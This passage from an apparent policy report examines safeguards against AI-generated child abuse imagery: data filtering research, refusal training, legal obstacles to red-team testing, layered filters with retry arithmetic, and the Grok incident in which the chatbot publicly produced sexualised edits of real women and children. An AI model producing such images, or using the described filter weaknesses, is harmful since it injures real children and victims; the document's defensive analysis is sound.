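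The strongest evidence for filtering is its effect on apparent age. Models trained on few images of children generated teenagers when prompted for a child. Even after further training, the children they generated looked about three years older than those from unfiltered models. Filtering therefore reduced what the models could do, though a 15-year-old is still legally a child.

Further training removed most of the remaining difficulty. After it, the filtered model from the smaller collection needed one more attempt than the unfiltered one, and the filtered model from the larger collection needed no more. Filtering also made no significant difference when the researchers adapted the models to the likeness of a particular child, which they tested with three child actors. The test was small, with ten pictures of each actor from each model and five team members as judges. But this is a serious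 weakness in filtering, because such images do the most direct harm to real children.

A better detector would not solve this. Creţu and colleagues imitated perfect filtering by testing an existing model on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training. The model could not draw the character from any description the researchers tried. After further training on pictures of the character, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

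Filtering training data may last longer in language models than in image models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues left text about dangerous biology out of a language model's training data and found that the gap remained after a good deal of later training. The difference makes sense because a body of expert knowledge is harder to learn than what something looks like.

The glasses test covers only pictures with faces, and nobody knows whether a model can combine a child with sexual content more or less easily than with glasses. The models tested were also much smaller than commercial ones. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well at commercial scale, because more pictures of children get past the filter and larger models generalise better.

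Developers could remove sexual content instead. Creţu and colleagues removed children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit", but removing sexual content seems the better choice for a general-purpose product. Families, schools and playgrounds are ordinary subjects, and without children in their training data, one model had more trouble drawing playgrounds and both drew mothers as older women. However, researchers showed that Stable Diffusion 2 could still produce explicit images, although its developers had removed the most explicit pictures from its training data.

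OpenAI researchers trained a model on data without any people and then could not get it to draw a person. Removing people from the training data probably prevents most misuse of a hosted model, but few customers want an image generator that cannot draw people.

### Training the model to refuse

In many chatbots that make pictures, a language model processes the user's request before it reaches an image generator. Developers train the language model on examples of requests it should decline. Unlike a list of banned words, the model can take the whole conversation into account, so it should stop most people who ask plainly for abuse imagery.

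The published evidence mostly concerns text. OpenAI's safety documents report near-perfect scores for its chat models on tests involving requests for sexual content about minors. OpenAI wrote these tests itself, and a high score on written requests is weak evidence of how the same product handles an uploaded photograph. Publishing the test questions could help offenders, so outsiders have few ways to check the scores.

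Anyone who holds a model's weights can undo changes the developer made to them. Refusal training is therefore useful on a hosted service, but in an open model it stops only people who make no effort to get around it.

### Testing before release

If a developer tested an image model by asking it for CSAM, a successful test would create an illegal image, and in most countries a good motive does not make that lawful. Developers therefore tend to test separately whether a model can draw realistic children and whether it can draw sexual content. A model that can do neither is probably safe as it stands. If it can do both, these tests don't show how easily it combines them.

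A thorough direct test would need many attempts. If 3,000 attempts produced no illegal image, testers could be 95% confident that the rate for requests like theirs was below about one in a thousand. A popular service receives millions of requests a day, and some users try harder than testers do. The result also applies only to the version tested, so it is weak evidence about an open model that users later alter.

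The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced in November 2025 that designated bodies, including AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF, would be legally allowed to test directly whether models can generate child abuse images. It also promised an expert group to design safeguards against leaks and protect testers' wellbeing.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which contains the power to authorise testers, received Royal Assent on 29 April, but the scheme was still not running in November. Ministers still have to decide who qualifies, where testers may keep illegal output and when they must destroy it. These rules matter because a store of generated abuse images in a developer's office would itself be dangerous. Authorisation in Britain would also not protect a company's staff if they ran the same test in California.

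American developers have much less protection. Federal law gives a person who possesses fewer than three abuse images a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police. That might help a tester who produced an illegal image by accident, but not one who set out to produce them repeatedly. The defence also covers possession but not production. Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who questioned NCMEC's statistics, and colleagues have argued for a safe harbour that would protect good-faith testers from prosecution.

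A Senate bill sponsored by John Cornyn and Andy Kim would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on screening training data for known CSAM, and would limit the liability of developers who follow it. The bill would not authorise anyone to generate test images, and no federal protection for doing so is known to have become law.

A safe harbour could also let a collector pose as a researcher, or a careless company create thousands of illegal images for little benefit. Britain's approach of approving testers in advance handles both risks better than a general exemption that courts would have to interpret after an arrest. It will help only if approval is quick enough to fit a developer's release schedule.

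### Checks around a hosted model

A hosted provider can run several filters alongside its model. One checks the request, another compares uploaded pictures with hash lists and looks for children in them, and a third examines the generated picture before the user sees it. The provider can update any of these within hours without retraining the model. An open model may come with similar filters, but they run as separate programs on the user's own computer.

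The checks work better together. Suppose a request filter stops 80% of abusive attempts and an output classifier stops 90% of the rest. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2% of attempts get through. But a user with unlimited attempts has a 22% chance of at least one success in 12 tries and an 87% chance in 100. If the provider closes the account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to 6%. Counting blocked attempts and acting on them therefore matters at least as much as improving the filters.

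Providers can also reasonably block much more than they report, because a wrong block does far less harm than a wrong report. A sensible provider would block on weak evidence and have a person review the case before reporting anyone.

Public evidence on how well these checks work is mostly indirect. NCMEC's reports of people uploading files with written prompts show that providers detect many attempts, but nobody outside the companies knows how many succeed.

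### How Grok's safeguards failed

xAI had all these controls available for its chatbot, Grok, and still allowed abuse on a huge scale. Grok works inside the social network X and on a separate website and app. Around the end of December 2025, X users began asking it in large numbers to alter photographs of real people, mostly women and girls, to show them in bikinis, transparent clothing or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly.

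The North Carolina Department of Justice cites a New York Times count of 4.4 million images in nine days. At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or about 8,400 an hour. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) cites a separate one-day analysis that found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour. The two counts roughly agree despite using different definitions and dates, which makes the scale credible.

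The number showing children is less certain. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, says users generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. Her source, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, estimated the figure from a sample. It counted sexualised images of children, which can include images of children in swimwear, so some may not meet a legal definition of CSAM. A smaller analysis by the Paris group AI Forensics suggests that Grok's separate website and app were worse. Almost 10% of 800 recovered items were realistic depictions of very young people in sexual activity, though the sample was not random. On 14 January, Elon Musk, who controls xAI, said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok.

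xAI changed the product in stages. On 9 January it limited Grok's image replies on X to paying subscribers, although everybody could still edit pictures by other routes. The European Commission did not consider this satisfactory, as Il Sole 24 Ore reported. On 14 January, xAI said that X users could no longer make Grok put real people in revealing clothes, but the separate app still allowed it. By 19 March, xAI had limited image generation on the website and app to subscribers as well.

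The North Carolina department said the first measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualised images. But charging for a harmful feature mainly reduces how many people use it, and payment records help police only after the harm is done. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described a report that explicit fakes were still on the platform.

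Regulators moved at very different speeds:

| Authority | What it did in 2026 | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Blocked Grok in January | Restored access by 1 February |
| Ofcom (UK) | Opened a case against X on 12 January | Open, no finding |
| UK Information Commissioner | Opened data protection cases against X and xAI on 3 February | No outcome known |
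| European Commission | Opened a case against X on 26 January | Undecided |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | Opened an investigation in February | No outcome known |
| Paris prosecutors | Searched X's offices on 3 February | No charges over the images known |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Investigated Grok's image tools | Found in June that Grok had broken privacy law |
| California Attorney General | Opened an investigation on 14 January | No outcome known |

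The three Asian governments got commitments from the company within weeks because they could block the service. A block also cuts off everyone who uses the chatbot lawfully, and a government that can impose one so fast could also do so for worse reasons. Britain and the EU have to give the company a chance to reply before they decide, which is fairer but has so far taken almost eleven months.

A gap in the law also limited Ofcom's case. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of regulatory decisions, Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, so the case concerns X. Ofcom then tested X and Grok with accounts its own researchers controlled. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content in October, after X fixed a fault that had let some accounts see pornography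 without an age check.

The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce such risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". She argues convincingly that X should not be able to leave out a chatbot built into its own platform. Her article also cites a claim that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, the failure had little to do with the limits of the technology.

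Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March over abuse images that a Grok user had made from their pictures. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) describes two more plaintiffs, including a girl who says her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her at 11. If that allegation is true, xAI either did not count abusive requests or did not act on the count.

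The expanded suit also names Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. It claims the company trained a model on a dataset containing explicit material, released it without adequate safeguards, and weakened its protections after users complained. The case could show whether a court will hold a developer responsible for what strangers do with an open-weight model. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports a separate proposed class action, which alleges that xAI trains Grok on Grok's own abusive output. These claims are unproven.

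xAI argues that the user is to blame. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly generating CSAM with Grok, the first case of its kind according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. The user is certainly responsible, but that does not excuse a company that could have refused the request. In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato wants the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. An order of that kind would be worth more to other potential victims than damages, though judges may find it hard to specify what the safeguards must achieve.

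### What companies promised and what they have published

In April 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and several smaller companies adopted child-safety principles that Thorn and All Tech Is Human had written. The principles cover a model's development, release and maintenance, and the companies agreed to publish progress. xAI was not an original signatory.

| Commitment | Published progress |
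|---|---|
| Remove CSAM from training data and report it | Amazon's totals, which turned out to be 99.6% false positives |
| Keep images of children apart from adult sexual content | No signatory is known to have published how many such images its filters miss |
| Test models for child safety throughout development | OpenAI's scores for text requests, but no full test of an image model |
| Release models only after evaluating them for child safety | Some descriptions of the process, but no known case of a company cancelling a release |
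| Detect and report abuse by users | Report counts from several companies |

The reporting figures are the most complete. OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the same period of 2024. The company attributed the rise partly to more staff and software for reviewing reports, more users, and new ways to upload images. The figures are evidence that the company is looking for abuse, but they don't measure how much it misses.

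Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, but they could still publish the proportion of children their data filters detect in an agreed set of lawful pictures, the number of accounts they close, and the average time between a user's first blocked attempt and the company's response. These figures would not reveal how a filter works. Creţu and colleagues published the detection rate for more than 20 detectors, so a large company could do the same for its own.
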